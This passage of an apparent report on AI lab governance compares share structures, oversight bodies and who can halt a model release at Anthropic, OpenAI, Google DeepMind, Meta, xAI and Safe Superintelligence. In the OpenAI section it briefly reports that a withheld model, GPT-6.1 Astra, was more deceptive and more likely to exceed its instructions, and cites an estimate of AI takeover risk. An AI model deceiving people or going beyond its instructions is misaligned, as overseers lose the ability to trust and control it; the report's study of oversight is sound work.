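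In 2026 Anthropic changed who controls the rest of the votes. In August, The Information's *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO* reported that the founders would receive extra votes for the first time, to help insulate them from outside shareholders. By late September Anthropic was asking shareholders to approve the plan, according to The Information's *Anthropic Seeks Palantir-Style Voting Control for Seven Co-Founders Ahead of IPO*. The company set out the result in its prospectus on 26 October, and its shares began trading on the Nasdaq on 19 November, as Scripps News' *Anthropic begins trading as a $1.5 trillion company* (2026) reported.

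The table shows the five classes of shares in the Anthropic prospectus, with some details from *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026).

| Class | Holder | Votes | Economic stake |
|---|---|---|---|
| T | The trust, with a single share | Elects and removes a majority of the directors | None |
| F | A company owned by the seven founders, with a single share | 50.1% on general matters, including the election of the other directors | None |
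| E | Employees other than the founders | Only certain limited matters | None |
| A | The public, the founders and other investors | One per share, and 49.9% in total | Yes |
| N | Mainly business partners such as Amazon and Google | None, except where the law requires a vote | Yes |

Before the listing, outside investors with voting preferred shares elected one director, Yasmin Razavi, according to *Anthropic's corporate structure* by the anonymous LessWrong writer loops (2026). Ordinary shareholders elected Dario Amodei and his sister Daniela, the company's president, and the trust filled the other four seats. The trust still fills four seats, but the founders' company now elects the other three, according to *Anthropic goes public* (Vonk, 2026). The new structure therefore shifted power from investors to the founders.

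The founders are Dario and Daniela Amodei, Tom Brown, Jack Clark, Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish and Chris Olah. Each owns about 240 million Class A shares, according to Lichtenberg. A rough calculation from the offer price shows how far their votes exceed their ownership:

Founders' shares: 7 × 240 million = 1.68 billion

All shares: $1.5 trillion ÷ $83 ≈ 18 billion

Founders' stake: 1.68 ÷ 18 ≈ 9%

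Founders' votes: 50.1% + (9% × 49.9%) ≈ 55%

The actual share of votes is somewhat higher, because Class N shares count toward the 18 billion but carry no votes. The founders have each pledged to give away 80 percent of their stake, but they would not lose control by doing so, because the Class F share's votes do not depend on how much else they own. Amodei also votes the shares of two charities under agreements the charities cannot revoke, according to *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026).

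If most of the founders can't agree how to vote the Class F share, its votes divide in the same proportions as the Class A votes. Seven founders voting yes or no will always produce a majority unless someone abstains, so this rule will matter mainly after one of them leaves. A three-to-three split among the remaining founders would then leave the decision to ordinary shareholders, perhaps on whether to give up revenue for safety. Unlike the trust's share, which has no expiry date, the Class F share disappears once the number of founders still at the company has been below three for 90 days.

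### If the trust and the founders disagree

If Amodei and the Responsible Scaling Officer approve a release that the trustees think should wait, and the report does not rely on marginal risk, the release does not need the trustees' approval. Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a German version of a Wall Street Journal article, describes the trust as able to stop company decisions, but in this case it would have to do so through the board.

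A board can overrule or replace a chief executive. If all four of the trust's directors agreed with the trustees, they could vote four to three to delay a release. The founders could not prevent this with their 50.1 percent, because the Class F share carries no vote on the trust's seats. But directors have to use their own judgment about what is best for the company, and they may find Amodei more convincing than the trustees. The trust could then remove them and elect others, but finding a suitable director can take months, and management can launch a model in a day.

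An empty seat makes the trust much weaker. Jay Kreps, one of its directors, resigned in May 2026, and loops found that the trust had not replaced him by 7 October. With three directors on each side, the board could tie, and under the charter then in force the chief executive broke ties unless he had a conflict of interest. The trust therefore lacked a working majority for at least four months. It could have avoided this by choosing somebody sooner, though perhaps not entirely by itself. Sharma notes that under the new charter, one of the trust's seats requires additional approval. Without that approval, the trust can be sure of filling only three seats.

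On other questions, each side can block the other. Under Delaware law, a merger or an important change to the charter generally needs the approval of both the board and the shareholders. The trust's directors can refuse to propose a sale of the company, and the founders can vote down a sale that the directors want. A deadlock over a sale leaves the company as it is. A deadlock over a model launch, however, leaves management's decision in place, so the founders prevail unless the trustees win the dispute.

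The founders might also try to change the trust itself. Its original 2023 design let a large enough majority of shareholders do so as a failsafe. AI Lab Watch's *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* objected that Anthropic had never shown that the trust could do anything shareholders disliked. Anthropic had not published the trust agreement, so nobody outside the company could check how large the majority had to be. In early October, loops found nothing in the charter that let shareholders override the trust and concluded that any such rule must be in the agreement. Anthropic filed the agreement with its prospectus three weeks later.

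Mowshowitz concluded from the prospectus that the founders can overrule the trust if the employees join them. The employees' Class E shares therefore matter more than their limited votes suggest. Business Standard's *Anthropic seeks 50.1% voting control for co-founders ahead of IPO* (2026) had described the shares as tie-breakers on some corporate issues. In a serious dispute, the founders would have to persuade the staff that the trustees were wrong.

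This is a better safeguard than a vote of investors, since many employees joined Anthropic because they worry about AI. But employees are not neutral, because most of them own shares that would lose value in a long delay, and they work for the people asking for their votes. According to Rijo, employees who leave for a rival also lose their Class E shares, so those who quit in protest to work at another lab would have no say. The trustees know all this and may avoid a confrontation they expect to lose, and then nobody outside would learn that they had objected.

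Outside shareholders can do little to defend the trust. According to Sharma, an investor or group must hold at least 10 percent of the relevant votes for a year before it can sue to enforce the trust agreement, and must keep that stake until the case ends. Ten percent of the whole company was worth $150 billion at the offer price, and 10 percent of the voting shares alone would be worth somewhat less. An investor who bought shares on the first day of trading could not qualify before November 2027. The trustees, Anthropic and the founders' company can also enforce the agreement, but two of the three might be the parties in breach.

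### What the law requires of the directors

According to its prospectus, Anthropic is a public benefit corporation whose directors must balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people materially affected by the company's conduct, and its stated purpose of developing and maintaining advanced AI responsibly for humanity's long-term good.

But Delaware law does not tell directors how much weight to give each interest. Under section 365 of the state's General Corporation Law, directors meet their duty if their decision is informed, disinterested, and not one that no person of sound judgment would approve. If a new model's test results were unclear, a board could delay the release because of the danger to the public, or go ahead because the revenue would pay for safety research and keep a careful company among the leading developers. It could defend either decision in court,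 provided it had studied the evidence.

Owning shares does not by itself make a director of such a company an interested party. A founder's 240 million shares were worth about $20 billion at the offer price, and about $4 billion would remain after the promised donations. Most people would say a $4 billion stake gives a director an interest in the company's next launch.

Only shareholders can sue over the balancing duty. Section 367 requires them to hold at least 2 percent of the company between them or, if the company is listed on a national exchange, shares worth at least $2 million if that is less. The listing therefore made a large difference:

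Before the listing, at the offer valuation: 2% × $1.5 trillion = $30 billion

After the listing: $2 million, or about 24,000 shares at $83

A moderately rich person or a small group of activists can now bring a case that only the largest investors could bring before. They would still have to overcome the standard in section 365, which is generous to directors. People harmed by a model cannot sue under this duty unless they own enough shares, though they may be able to sue on other grounds.

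The law is more useful to a board that wants to be careful, because directors who give up revenue for safety can point to the company's purpose if shareholders complain. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* says that the legal form allows directors to consider the public but does not make them accountable to it. Anthropic created the trust to fill this gap by letting people who don't profit from the company's shares choose most of the directors.

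### The trustees

The trust has five seats, and Lichtenberg reported that four were filled in late October 2026:

- Neil "Buddy" Shah, the chair, runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative and used to be a managing director at GiveWell, which assesses charities.
- Richard Fontaine, a former foreign policy adviser to Senator John McCain, heads a national security think tank, the Center for a New American Security.
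- Ben Bernanke chaired the US Federal Reserve and joined the trust in June 2026.
- Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist, joined in October. He shared in the discovery that the universe is expanding at an accelerating rate, and belongs to JASON, a group of scientists who advise the US government on national security.

This is a strong group for many purposes. Bernanke made decisions in a financial crisis with little time and poor information, and Stubbs can follow a technical argument and has experience with secret material. Fontaine should be able to judge a claim about foreign spies or weapons. All four have reputations that don't depend on Anthropic, which should make it easier for them to say no.

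None of the current trustees is known mainly for work on AI safety, although Anthropic lists that first among the trust's areas of expertise. Mowshowitz thinks the trust looks like a good governance body but not an AI safety body, and its present membership supports that view. Paul Christiano, an original trustee and a leading researcher on how to keep AI systems under control, left in 2024.

The hardest decisions at Anthropic now depend on technical judgment. A trustee without a background in AI can ask good questions about the claim that a model is unlikely to have strong hidden abilities, but may find it hard to reject the answers when Anthropic's scientists all agree. The power to demand an outside review helps if the trustees know when to use it. Someone who has tested frontier models professionally would be a good choice for the vacant seat.

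According to Anthropic's announcement of Fontaine's appointment, the trustees normally choose their own successors in consultation with the company. They serve one-year terms. Management can't appoint a friendly trustee by itself, but the short terms and the consultation could both discourage people who are likely to cause trouble.

### Protection from shareholders and concentration in the founders

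The structure does protect Anthropic from impatient investors. Holders of Class A shares "generally will not be able to affect the outcome" of votes, according to the prospectus. A hedge fund that bought every share on the market could not replace the board to force an early launch. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) considers this a possible protection for long-term research. Of the 31 US technology companies that went public in 2025, 15 also had more than one class of shares, according to figures Lichtenberg cites from Jay Ritter, a finance professor at the University of Florida.

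In most of these companies, the founders' extra votes protect whatever the founders want, and the same is true at Anthropic if the trust is passive. Vonk points out that seven founders and five trustees will decide what happens to a system that millions of people rely on, and that the company has deliberately removed shareholder oversight. The founders wrote in a letter to investors that they want to keep the option of slowing down for safety, even if they lose their competitive position. They gave Mythos Preview as an example.

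But in that case the founders chose to wait, so we can't infer from it what would happen if they wanted to go ahead and somebody else wanted to stop them. A structure that works only while the founders are cautious adds little to their caution. The founders may also change their minds, or others may come to dominate the group as some leave. An investor who worried about safety would have no more influence over them than one who wanted faster growth.

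Sharma asks who could make Anthropic miss its revenue target. He imagines a launch for which the company has already given customers delivery dates and reserved computing capacity. The safety team wants more tests, but the finance chief sees that a delay would reduce the quarter's revenue. He thinks a company should decide in advance who can pause the launch and who can override the pause, and should record the reasons before the release, so that the chief executive cannot go ahead first and explain later. Under Anthropic's ordinary procedure, however, the chief executive approves the plan before the board and the trust receive the explanation.

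Sharma also wants boards to work out what a 90-day delay would cost before they approve a launch. Anthropic has enough money for such a delay, but some of its funding may depend on growth. Google can tie $30 billion of its funding for Anthropic to revenue targets, according to Rijo, and the targets are blacked out in the published contract. If a delay made Anthropic miss a target, it could lose funding as well as sales. Google has no vote on the release, but the risk of losing its funding could make the directors hesitate.

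The trust would be more likely to act in such a case if every major release required its approval. It could then stop a release by withholding approval, whereas now it has to persuade or replace directors while the launch goes ahead. Anthropic already accepts this arrangement for reports that rely on marginal risk. Extending it to the most capable models would slow some launches by a few days or weeks and give the trustees a regular reason to learn what they are approving.

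## Who can stop a release at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI and Safe Superintelligence

No dispute between Anthropic's trustees and its founders has become public, so nobody knows who would win one. OpenAI's board, which had full legal authority over the company, fired the chief executive in November 2023, but he returned within five days. OpenAI has since rebuilt its governance under pressure from two state attorneys general, and one of its committees now has more formal power over releases than Anthropic's trust does. Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI have no comparable body, and Safe Superintelligence has not announced one.

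### OpenAI's first two structures

Sam Altman, Elon Musk and others founded OpenAI in December 2015 as a nonprofit. Its backers pledged $1 billion but donated only about $130 million. A nonprofit can't sell shares, so OpenAI had no good way to pay for the computing power its researchers wanted.

In 2019 OpenAI created a subsidiary that could take investors' money but capped their returns. The first investors could receive up to 100 times what they put in, and anything above that would go to the nonprofit. A cap that high only matters if a company becomes enormously valuable, so it did little to reduce the pressure to grow in the early years.

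OpenAI's nonprofit board controlled the for-profit subsidiary and owed its duty to the mission of ensuring that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity. The subsidiary's operating agreement advised investors to view their money "in the spirit of a donation". Microsoft still committed about $13 billion, without getting a seat on the board. Employees received stakes that they could occasionally sell to outside investors. The directors were free to ignore financial returns, but they depended on employees and an investor with a great deal of money at stake.

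### The dismissal and return of Sam Altman

On Friday 17 November 2023, four of the six directors dismissed Altman. They were Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, and three outsiders, Adam D'Angelo, Tasha McCauley and Helen Toner. In their announcement, they accused Altman of not being "consistently candid in his communications with the board", but gave no examples. Microsoft learned of the dismissal only shortly before the public did. Greg Brockman, the company's president, resigned the same day, after the directors removed him as chairman.

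By Monday Microsoft had offered Altman and Brockman a new research unit and was ready to hire any colleagues who followed them. More than 700 of about 770 employees, including Sutskever, signed a letter threatening to leave unless the directors resigned. Late on Tuesday OpenAI announced that Altman would return. D'Angelo kept his seat, and the other three directors who had dismissed Altman left the board.

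The directors had acted within their legal powers, and neither Microsoft nor the employees had a vote. They lost partly because the staff had shares to sell. Investors were about to buy employees' stakes at a price that valued OpenAI at $86 billion, compared with $29 billion earlier that year. For an employee whose stake was worth $1 million at the earlier price:

$1 million × 86 ÷ 29 ≈ $3 million

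The dismissal put this sale in doubt, so staff who wanted Altman back for reasons such as loyalty or confidence in his leadership also had a strong financial reason.

Microsoft's offer made the staff's threat to leave credible. Microsoft owned the data centres and had a licence to OpenAI's technology, so the staff could have continued much of the same work there. The board might have kept legal control of an organisation with almost no employees.

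The directors also made employees choose between a chief executive they knew and a board that wouldn't tell them what he had done. Toner said in 2024 that Altman had withheld information for years, that he had given the board inaccurate accounts of the company's safety processes, and that the directors learned about the launch of ChatGPT from Twitter. Sutskever later testified that he had prepared a 52-page memo about Altman's conduct. If the directors had published two or three specific complaints on the Friday, the staff could at least have judged whether the complaints were serious.

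### Rival readings of 2023

People most often conclude that a nonprofit can't really control a company that needs investors. On this view, the board's authority lasted only until someone tested it, and any future board would face the same pressure from staff and investors.

Others blame how the directors handled the firing. They had not prepared a public explanation, secured a permanent successor or won over the senior staff. OpenAI had two interim chief executives in three days. With better preparation, the board might have kept enough employees to survive, even though Microsoft had offered them jobs.

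Altman's supporters think the employees corrected a bad decision by a small group that didn't understand the company. The law firm WilmerHale, which OpenAI's new board hired to investigate, partly supported this view in March 2024. It found that the old board had acted within its discretion but that Altman's conduct did not require his removal. It attributed the dismissal to a breakdown in trust, not to concerns about product safety or the pace of development.

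The board still won some concessions. Altman and Brockman returned to OpenAI without board seats, and Altman agreed to an investigation. He rejoined the board only after the law firm WilmerHale had completed the investigation.

The directors' poor preparation probably explains much of the result, but money explains why they had so little time to recover. WilmerHale's finding also limits what we can learn from the case about releases. The directors put the whole company at risk by trying to remove a popular leader. Stopping one model would risk a few months of growth, and few employees would leave over that, so a board might win a dispute over a release even if it could not dismiss the chief executive. But if he ignored its decision, it would need a credible threat to replace him.

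Anthropic's trust faces some of the same dangers. The company's employees own valuable shares, and its largest suppliers have their own data centres and AI teams. The trustees would be much better prepared if they had chosen a possible successor and written down their reasons before a crisis.

### The restructuring of October 2025

After the crisis, OpenAI's leaders proposed ending the nonprofit's control of the company. State attorneys general supervise charities, so the plan could proceed only if Kathy Jennings of Delaware, where OpenAI is incorporated, and Rob Bonta of California, where it operates, did not oppose it. Jennings began her review in October 2024. Under Delaware law, she represents the people a charity is meant to benefit, which in OpenAI's case is all of humanity.

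In April 2025 a group of nonprofits, labour leaders and foundations petitioned Bonta to protect the charity's assets. OpenAI accused them of "serious misconceptions" in its *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025). But by the time it sent the response in May, OpenAI had already given up its original plan and agreed to keep the nonprofit in charge.

On 28 October 2025, OpenAI's capped-profit company became a public benefit corporation called OpenAI Group, with ordinary shares and no limit on investors' returns. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received 26 percent of the company, according to Yuliya Kotova of Oninvest. Microsoft received about 27 percent, and current and former employees and other investors received 47 percent. OpenAI agreed to buy a further $250 billion of computing from Microsoft, Fortune (2025) reported.

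The OpenAI Foundation owns 26 percent of the company but controls it through a special class of shares, Class N. According to the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), the foundation's board alone appoints the company's directors and can remove them. The company needs the foundation's written approval to create other shares that can vote on directors, so a new investor can't take over the board by buying shares. It also needs that approval to change its mission or to sell itself or a material part of its assets.

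The foundation's board could decide on its own to give up the foundation's Class N shares. The foundation must give the attorney general 21 days' notice before it consents to a change of control, a new mission for the company or a weakening of the Class N rights. He can hire experts to study the proposal at the foundation's expense. The notice does not give him a veto, but it gives him time to go to court. A court in San Francisco settles disputes about the agreement, and neither side can end the agreement without the other's consent.

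Jennings and Bonta also required OpenAI's directors to consider only the mission when deciding on safety and security, according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). An OpenAI director who voted for a dangerous launch to raise the share price would break this rule. Anthropic's directors, by contrast, must balance several interests.

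This duty is much clearer than Anthropic's, but a director thinking only about the mission could still approve a risky launch if they accepted the collective-action argument that Anthropic uses to justify continuing.

The foundation also has a financial interest of its own:

26% × $500 billion = $130 billion

At that valuation, a 10 percent fall in the company's value would cost the foundation $13 billion that it could have spent on charity. The foundation's directors will know this figure, although they must not weigh it in a safety decision.

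Critics disagree about how much the attorneys general achieved. Not For Private Gain, a coalition that had opposed the original plan, counted 20 concessions in its *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) and called the outcome "a substantial improvement", but it still thought the structure contradicted OpenAI's charitable purpose. Robert Weissman of the consumer group Public Citizen told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the nonprofit's control "is illusory", because there was no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the business.

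Weissman overlooks 2023, when the nonprofit's board tried to impose its will and failed. The new structure makes another attempt less likely in one respect, because nearly all the foundation's directors, including Altman, also sat on the company's board when the restructuring took effect. People who spend most of their time overseeing a business will find it hard to remove themselves for running it badly. California requires the directors who sit on both boards to take annual training about their separate duties, partly from the company's own compliance officer, but having more directors with no seat on the company's board would help more.

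### OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee

Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, a group of senior employees called the Safety Advisory Group assesses a model and makes a recommendation. Altman, or someone he designates, then decides whether to release it. The Safety and Security Committee can overrule that decision.

OpenAI's committee is part of the foundation's board, which keeps it somewhat separate from the business. It can require further safeguards or halt a release even when the model has been cleared under the company's own risk thresholds. This matters because frameworks have gaps. Anthropic's, for example, has no threshold for cyberattacks.

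The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, is a professor of computer science at Carnegie Mellon University. He can't join the company's board, but he may attend all its meetings and must receive the same information as its directors. The company also had to sign a contract that in effect requires the committee's approval for the company's safety and security decisions. The committee has the final say on releases such as Astra, according to *OpenAI додає до своєї ради директорів відомого борця зі штучним інтелектом* (Сизов, 2026), a Ukrainian version of a TechCrunch report.

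The committee's main weakness is that the foundation's board can reduce its powers. The board must notify the attorneys general first but does not need their permission. The committee's members are also part-time directors who rely on the company for most of what they know, so they can't halt a model over a test result that nobody has shown them.

Paul Christiano, who left Anthropic's trust in 2024, joined the committee in September 2026. He helped develop the method labs use to train models on human feedback, so he brings the committee technical experience that Anthropic's present trustees mostly lack. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (2026), he wrote that the AI industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level. He asked people to judge OpenAI by behaviour that outsiders can verify.

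Two months later he put the risk of an AI takeover in the next year at about 10 percent and said of the labs' work on better algorithms, "I think they should stop that right now" (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*). A company that wanted a quiet committee would not have appointed him. But he is only one member, and his colleagues have not publicly backed his call to stop this work.

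### Whether the committee has stopped a release

Kolter told the Associated Press in November 2025 that the committee could ask for a model to be delayed until the company had put safeguards in place. He declined to say whether it had ever done so, because its proceedings are confidential.

The best candidate since then is GPT-6.1 Astra. OpenAI had planned to release it in October 2026 but announced in late September that it would not, because the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (CBS News, *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*, 2026). Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it had done badly on alignment tests. *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call* (Jackson, 2026) reports that it was more deceptive than earlier models and more likely to exceed its instructions to complete a task.

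This was a costly decision. It became public the day before DevDay, OpenAI's event for developers, and some users said they would switch to Anthropic. Critics suspected a publicity stunt, but Jackson points out that investors had been reacting badly to news about safety, so OpenAI had little reason to expect a reward from them. OpenAI gave up less than it would have by abandoning the underlying model, which it kept and plans to build later versions on. Even so, OpenAI is one of the few labs that have publicly withheld a scheduled model because it failed safety tests.

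The episode doesn't show that the committee works. Nobody has said publicly that the committee ordered the decision, and managers may have made it themselves before the committee had to act. They may have been cautious, or they may have expected the committee to refuse. In the second case the committee would have influenced the decision without using its power, but outsiders can't tell the two cases apart. A one-line statement after each major release, saying whether the committee had approved, delayed or changed the release, would show what the committee did without revealing anything secret.

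Jackson thinks OpenAI made the right decision but that no private company should be making it. He notes that rivals may exploit a careful lab's delay and that Google, Meta and xAI have strong reasons to rush because they are behind.

Two disputes in 2026 raise doubts about how much the committee is told. In August, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded the preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks from its models. OpenAI denied this and said the team still existed (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*). Readers have little basis for choosing between the accounts, because a company can keep a team's name after moving most of its members elsewhere.

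In October OpenAI fired three safety researchers, who then wrote to the committee and two other oversight bodies. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, Korbak, Wang and Balesni deny that they leaked information to the press and say they believed they were following the company's rules for working with outside experts. They fear that their colleagues are now afraid to raise concerns. This is their side of an employment dispute, and OpenAI may have had good reasons that it can't publish. But fear among the staff would weaken the committee whether or not the dismissals were fair, because the people who test models are its best source of information about problems.

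The letter also mentions that 394 OpenAI employees signed a petition for the industry to slow down. In 2023, staff protected the chief executive from the board. A few hundred employees in a company of thousands could not repeat that, but they might make it harder for managers to defy a committee that wanted to delay a release.

### OpenAI's route to a public listing

OpenAI announced on 8 June 2026 that it had confidentially filed for a stock market listing. An analyst quoted in *OpenAI files confidential SEC paperwork for IPO* (O'Brien, 2026) thought the company had few other sources of the capital it needs. Investors had already put in more than $180 billion, according to *Sam Altman says OpenAI’s IPO window has been pushed to 2027* (Garfinkle, 2026).

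In May, a judge dismissed Musk's lawsuit to remove Altman and undo OpenAI's restructuring, after a jury found that Musk had sued too late. The court therefore never decided whether the restructuring had betrayed the charity's purpose.

In September, Altman ruled out listing OpenAI in 2026, telling Fortune that "given everything happening with safety", it would be an ill-advised moment to go public. In June, however, Quartz (2026) had relayed a New York Times report that advisers had given Altman a choice between waiting until 2027 for a $1 trillion valuation and listing sooner for less. He reportedly refused to consider less than $1 trillion. Both explanations may be true, but the financial one came first, so the delay is weak evidence that OpenAI puts safety ahead of money.

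The company's finances have since become tighter. It had hoped to raise $30 billion at a valuation of at least $1.4 trillion, but investors showed less interest than it expected. It now wants up to $20 billion at $1.25 trillion and expects to list in the first half of 2027, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues* (2026). PitchBook (2026) reported that OpenAI missed several monthly revenue targets early in the year and put its infrastructure obligations at $1.15 trillion. Those obligations equal this many years of revenue, at the two ends of the earlier estimate for July:

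$1,150 billion ÷ $54 billion ≈ 21 years

$1,150 billion ÷ $32 billion ≈ 36 years

The same ratio for Anthropic is about 13 years. The comparison is rough because OpenAI's revenue has probably grown since July and the two companies may count their obligations differently. It still suggests that OpenAI is less able to go without a new product and depends more on investors' confidence. A committee's decision to halt a model would hurt the company most in the months before the listing.

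A stock market listing would not by itself weaken the foundation, because new shareholders would not get Class N shares. Employees could easily sell their shares on the market instead of relying on a private sale that a boardroom crisis could cancel. They would also see within minutes how much a halted release had lowered the value of their shares.

### Google DeepMind

Google DeepMind doesn't have to fund itself, because it belongs to Alphabet, Google's parent company. Alphabet's revenue passed $400 billion in 2025, mostly from advertising, and its profit was about $132 billion. The $7.9 billion that a three-month delay might cost Anthropic, in the earlier illustration, would be about three weeks of that profit. Alphabet also tolerated years of losses at DeepMind after Google bought the lab in 2014, and in 2019 it cancelled £1.1 billion that DeepMind owed.

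DeepMind's founders tried to limit Google's control over the lab. When they sold the company, Google agreed to set up an ethics board, but it never published the members' names. The founders then negotiated for years to make DeepMind a separate legal entity with a structure closer to a nonprofit's, because they thought a single corporation should not control very powerful AI. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2021 that Google had ended the talks. In 2023 Google merged DeepMind with Google Brain, its other main AI research group, and made the combined lab responsible for the company's central products.

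Google DeepMind has no board of its own that could refuse an order from Alphabet. Google's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, hold just over half of Alphabet's votes. Alphabet is an ordinary corporation, so its directors have no legal duty to balance profit against a public purpose, but they may choose caution if they think it serves shareholders in the long run.

Inside Google DeepMind, a Responsibility and Safety Council reviews projects and releases, and an AGI Safety Council led by co-founder Shane Legg studies risks from very powerful systems. The people on these councils know the models well and can ask for changes early, when they are still easy to make. But they work for the company that wants to launch, and outsiders don't learn how they decided.

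Google's caution about releasing chatbots has depended heavily on its competitors. By 2021 it had a capable conversational model, LaMDA, but chose not to release it publicly, partly because of worries about safety and its reputation. A lab that needed revenue would have found it much harder to hold the model back. Two of the researchers behind LaMDA left in frustration and started their own company. Google announced its own chatbot, Bard, about ten weeks after OpenAI launched ChatGPT in November 2022.

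Bloomberg reported that in March 2023 the head of Google's AI governance group overruled members of her team who thought Bard was not ready. She said she had passed the question to senior managers, who decided on a limited, experimental launch. In both accounts, the reviewers' objection did not stop the release. Google used the same "experimental" label for Gemini 2.5 Pro two years later.

Advertising income can fund Google DeepMind through a delay, so Alphabet can afford to hold back a model for much longer than OpenAI can. Alphabet still has product deadlines, because people who get their answers from a rival's chatbot may stop using Google's search engine and seeing its advertisements. The executives who decide whether to delay a release are also responsible for protecting the search business, and no independent body can make them wait.

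### Meta and xAI

Meta also depends on advertising, which supplied nearly all of its roughly $200 billion in revenue in 2025. Mark Zuckerberg, its chairman and chief executive, owns about 13 percent of the shares. His shares carry ten votes each, so he has about 61 percent of the votes and can outvote all the other shareholders combined.

Under Meta's framework, a leadership team reviews each frontier model and can demand more tests or safeguards before approving it. Everyone on that team ultimately reports to Zuckerberg. In 2020, he overruled senior staff who supported a permanent ban on Instagram filters that imitate cosmetic surgery, according to documents in a lawsuit by Massachusetts. He wrote that he had seen no data showing the filters were harmful. The stakes were far smaller than with a dangerous AI model, but people who try to stop a launch when the evidence is unclear are likely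 to face the same argument.

There is no public record of Meta stopping a finished model because of catastrophic risk. Zuckerberg wrote in July 2025 that, for safety reasons, the company would have to be careful about which models' weights it published. That change of policy also suited Meta commercially, because it is easier to charge for a model whose weights are private.

Musk has even more freedom at xAI. He incorporated the company in March 2023 as a public benefit corporation in Nevada, and later that month he signed an open letter asking labs to pause training their most powerful systems for six months. By May 2024 xAI had dropped its public benefit status without announcing it, and CNBC discovered the change more than a year later. Musk had meanwhile sued OpenAI for abandoning its charitable purpose.

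Losing the status probably made little practical difference, because someone would have had to sue a company Musk controlled to enforce the duty. But it removed the one legal commitment xAI had made to the public when it was founded, and that it happened quietly suggests nobody in the company was able or willing to defend it.

xAI merged with Musk's social network X in March 2025, and SpaceX, his rocket company, bought the combined business in February 2026. Musk controls most of SpaceX's votes, so the purchase did not change who is in charge. It did change where the money comes from. xAI had been spending about $1 billion a month and relied on frequent fundraising. It can now draw on SpaceX's launches and satellite internet service, and on the sale of its spare computing capacity to customers such as Anthropic. SpaceX has since sold shares to the public, but outside shareholders can't outvote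 Musk.

The clearest case of xAI restricting a product came after outside pressure. In January 2026, people used its chatbot, Grok, to make sexualised images of real women and children. Indonesia and Malaysia blocked Grok, and the British regulator opened an investigation. X then restricted the image feature. xAI has never announced an internal body that can halt releases, though one could have acted before the governments did.

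Because Zuckerberg and Musk control their companies, either could stop a release immediately, without persuading a board or worrying that shareholders would replace him. A founder who became seriously alarmed could act faster than Anthropic's trust or OpenAI's committee. But if his staff are alarmed and he isn't, they can only argue with him, resign or tell the public. Whether the company holds back then depends on the judgment of one person, who has usually invested a lot of money and pride in winning.

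### Safe Superintelligence

Sutskever, who had voted to dismiss Altman and then signed the letter asking for his return, left OpenAI in May 2024. A month later he founded Safe Superintelligence with Daniel Gross and Daniel Levy. The company planned to release nothing until it had built a safe superintelligence, an AI system far more capable than people. It promised in its founding statement that this would keep its work "insulated from short-term commercial pressures".

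Investors including Alphabet and the chip maker Nvidia had provided Safe Superintelligence with about $3 billion by April 2025, when they valued it at $32 billion. The founders have not published a safety framework or said who could overrule Sutskever, who became chief executive after Gross left for Meta in 2025. The company has had no product to release, so nobody has had to block one.

This arrangement removes several of the pressures on a commercial lab. The company has no customers to lose to a competitor, no delivery dates and no quarterly sales figures. If researchers see a worrying result, waiting another month costs only that month's salaries and computing. The company also doesn't add to the race by selling a stronger model that competitors feel they must beat.

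It has much less money than its competitors, however. Anthropic's spending on compute in the first half of 2026 came to:

55% × $16.3 billion ≈ $9 billion in six months, or $1.5 billion a month

All the capital that Safe Superintelligence had raised by April 2025 would cover two months of this spending. The comparison exaggerates the gap in research, because Anthropic uses much of its capacity to serve customers. Sutskever made the same point in November 2025, arguing that his company had more computing power for research than its total suggested. But if the most capable systems need training runs that cost tens of billions of dollars, Safe Superintelligence will have to raise more money, and investors will want to see evidence of progress, possibly by a deadline.

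Those investors will eventually expect a return, and the company can't justify a $32 billion valuation without ever selling anything. The pressure to release has therefore only been postponed, and it may be stronger when it arrives because the company's whole value would then depend on a single launch. OpenAI is a discouraging precedent. It also began as a research lab without products, but research became so expensive that within four years it created a company for investors.

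Waiting also carries a safety risk. Companies that sell gradually stronger models learn how users misuse them and what faults they have while the models are still fairly weak. A lab that releases only its final system would learn much of this when mistakes are most dangerous. Sutskever conceded in the same interview that it was valuable to let people see powerful AI before it was finished, and that the company might release something earlier than he had planned.

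A lab with no sales also attracts less scrutiny. California's SB 53 requires a safety framework only from developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, so a company could train a very dangerous model on investors' money without having to publish a framework. Funding a lab without products protects well against hurried launches, but it would work better with a published rule about who decides when to release a model. The founders could write that rule now, while nobody is pressing them for a release.

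### The five labs compared

| Lab | Main source of money | Who controls it | Who can halt a release | Whether anyone has |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Sales and investors | The OpenAI Foundation, which appoints the company's directors | Managers, or the foundation's Safety and Security Committee | OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1 Astra in 2026; the committee's part is unknown |
| Google DeepMind | Alphabet, mostly from advertising | Alphabet, where Page and Brin hold just over half the votes | Internal councils and executives | Google held back LaMDA until ChatGPT appeared; no known case of a council stopping a frontier model |
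| Meta | Advertising | Zuckerberg, with about 61 percent of the votes | A leadership team under Zuckerberg | No public case involving catastrophic risk |
| xAI | SpaceX's businesses and investors | Musk, through SpaceX | Musk; no independent body announced | Restricted Grok's image tools after governments intervened |
| Safe Superintelligence | Investors | Not published; Sutskever is chief executive | Not published | No product to release |

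## Changing the framework under competition

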